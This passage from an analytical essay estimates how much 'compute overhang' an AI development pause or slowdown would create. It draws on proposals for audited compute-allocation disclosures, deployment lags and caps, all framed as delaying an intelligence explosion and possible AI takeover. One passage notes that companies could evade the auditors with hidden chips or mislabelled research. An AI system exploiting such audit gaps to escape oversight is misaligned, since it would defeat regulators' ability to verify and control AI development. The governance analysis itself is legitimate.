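| Computing per dollar | 64 | 2.9 | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 43 | 6 to 147 |
| Spending | 8 | 8 | 5.8 to 10.6 |
| All three | about 32,000 | about 1,000 | about 80 to 4,600 |

The new total is about a thirtieth of Logan's, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from algorithms. A factor of 1,000 over three years is a factor of ten a year, the same as ordinary progress at these rates. A pause of this kind can't give labs more than they would have had anyway, unless it changes how fast the inputs grow. The danger is that labs might use three years of accumulated inputs in a few months.

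The increase in hardware would matter most if the pause began just before an intelligence explosion. Chips and spending together multiply compute by about 23. At the AI Futures Project's rate, ten times the compute gives five times the speed, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about six weeks. If speed grows only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would take about two and a half months.

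### Whether the inputs would keep growing

The post Logan was answering argues that these rates wouldn't continue during a pause, because investment in chips and research would fall and fewer people would enter the field. Each of these inputs is a bottleneck, and some steps have to happen in order, so labs might need nearly as long to work through the backlog after a pause as they would have needed without one.

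Its author saw the shortage of AI chips at the time as strong evidence for this view. Logan thought it was evidence against the view, because chips would become more plentiful while labs waited. The author answered that manufacturers who expand cautiously during a boom would expand even more cautiously if their largest customers cut their orders. Logan replied that factories can only grow so fast, and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, has a reason to produce less than buyers want.

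If factory capacity limits chip output, a moderate fall in demand would have little effect on output at first, because other waiting buyers would take the chips that AI labs no longer wanted. Output would fall only once total demand dropped below what the factories could make.

Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a cap on the largest training runs would reduce its need for chips much less than a ban on all AI research would. Customers might also use the spare chips. A Semafor columnist argues that even if frontier development stopped today, existing models could drive years of innovation and growth, but only with more data centres. That supports Logan's prediction that demand for running existing models would keep rising, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

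How much overhang each year adds also depends on the length of the pause. Epoch AI expects companies to invest in stages, checking the returns before deciding whether to invest more. A pause would weaken the case for the next round of investment, but data centres already under construction would still open. One commenter on the post estimated that research on new chips wouldn't start to fall for a few years, because of existing commitments. So a one-year pause would probably create about as much overhang as the usual growth rates imply, while each later year of a long pause would add less. If all three inputs grew at half their usual rate on a logarithmic scale, three years would give a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000.

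Algorithmic progress might not depend on demand for chips at all. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that a policy that only delays training runs would create a "software overhang", because researchers would keep finding better methods. Progress could then come in sudden bursts when regulators approved new runs. In the meantime, China or anyone else could steal the unused methods. Lifland therefore favors slowing software research as well.

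Limiting compute could even speed up some work on efficiency. A commenter on AI Impacts' piece suggested that labs neglect difficult efficiency improvements because using more chips is easier. If a pause made labs look for those improvements, and some of those improvements also worked at larger scale, capabilities could eventually exceed the level they would have reached without a pause, which none of the simple models allow for.

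*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* points in the opposite direction. It measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, which can only happen if algorithmic progress slows too. But a cap on training runs might leave plenty of chips for experiments, so the result applies more clearly to a slowdown in the supply of chips than to a pause in using them.

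### Slowing down with the chips still running

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal shows how labs could slow down without leaving chips idle. AI companies would regularly disclose what they use their compute for, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses.

Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical disclosure in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute. The share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Safety and other research, taken together, rises from 4 to 11 per cent, as does the share for systems that detect misuse. Idle chips stay at 7 per cent.

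If the company ended the arrangement, it could multiply its compute for capabilities research by 64/19, or about 3.4, almost immediately. If we count customer data that the company later trains on, the shares are 66 and 20 per cent, and the factor is 3.3. Under the stricter 15 per cent cap that Larsen and Dean also consider, the factor would be about 4.3. The only physical obstacle is that customers would lose most of their service.

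With 3.4 times the compute, research would be about 1.8 times as fast on Gan's square-root assumption, and 2.3 times as fast if ten times the compute gives five times the speed. More importantly, the company would be able to do research again, but it would still be missing the work it hadn't done that year. Its chips would have spent the year mostly answering customers' questions, and it couldn't have saved that computing power for later.

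The company would still restart with more chips than it would have had at the same stage without the slowdown. If it is a year behind and its total compute has grown 2.2-fold in that year, then under the square-root assumption it would progress about 1.5 times as fast as it otherwise would have at that stage. This rebound would be much milder than the one Belrose feared, and at that speed the company would take years to recover the lost time.

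Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year's delay most likely isn't enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan. Companies could run research on chips that auditors don't see, or label capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean think extra checks could keep the auditors' error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap might be using 21 per cent.

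A related policy leaves finished models, rather than chips, unused. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggested barring companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. When such a rule ended, researchers could immediately switch to models up to nine months more advanced. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds compute caps about as good as these lags or slightly better. It recommends combining the two if politically feasible, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag has more lasting benefits.

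Reallocation is an awkward case for the parity objection. It creates an overhang, but ending it wouldn't make up for most of the lost research. Because the rebound would be small, someone who opposes a pause only because of overhangs has much less reason to oppose this kind of slowdown, and correspondingly little reason to race.

### How quickly extra compute becomes capability

None of these figures shows how soon a lab with 1,000 times its old resources would have a far more capable model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. Three tenfold increases in compute would therefore produce something more like three equal gains in capability than a 1,000-fold gain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds a similar pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model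 families, where multiplying training compute by a given factor multiplies the length of the tasks the models can complete by a roughly constant factor. But these results come from finished training runs and don't show how long a lab would need to plan and carry out a much larger one.

Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year between the start of a project and a finished product. At that rate, a project using 23 times as much hardware would take about 1.4 years longer. Part of that time presumably goes into building data centres, which might already exist after a pause, so someone who expects a jump can reasonably argue that the delay would be shorter. Labs would still need time to learn how to use the hardware, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that this can hold a company back even when it has the chips.

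The post that Logan was answering argues that a pause leaves researchers less time near the end only if labs absorb the overhang faster than AI would otherwise have passed through the same capability levels. If both would take two years, researchers lose nothing. The author thought the loss would be serious only if labs absorbed the overhang within months, or a year at most, and doubted that they could. With automated research, however, both periods could be much shorter.

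*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a slowdown and assumes that better software becomes harder to find as labs make progress, which is a standard way to model research. It also assumes that a lab can keep building on its existing AI models and never has to start training again from scratch. If new architectures require a fresh start, a lab with a tenth of the compute would fall further behind than the paper's model predicts. The model could also understate a rebound after a pause, because a lab with spare chips could retrain from scratch quickly.

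Informed estimates of how much lost time AI labs can recover after a delay differ widely. Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects that research to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies that labs recover about 95 per cent of the lost time. Outsiders won't know who was right even after Anthropic releases the model, because they can't observe when it would have been ready without the delay.
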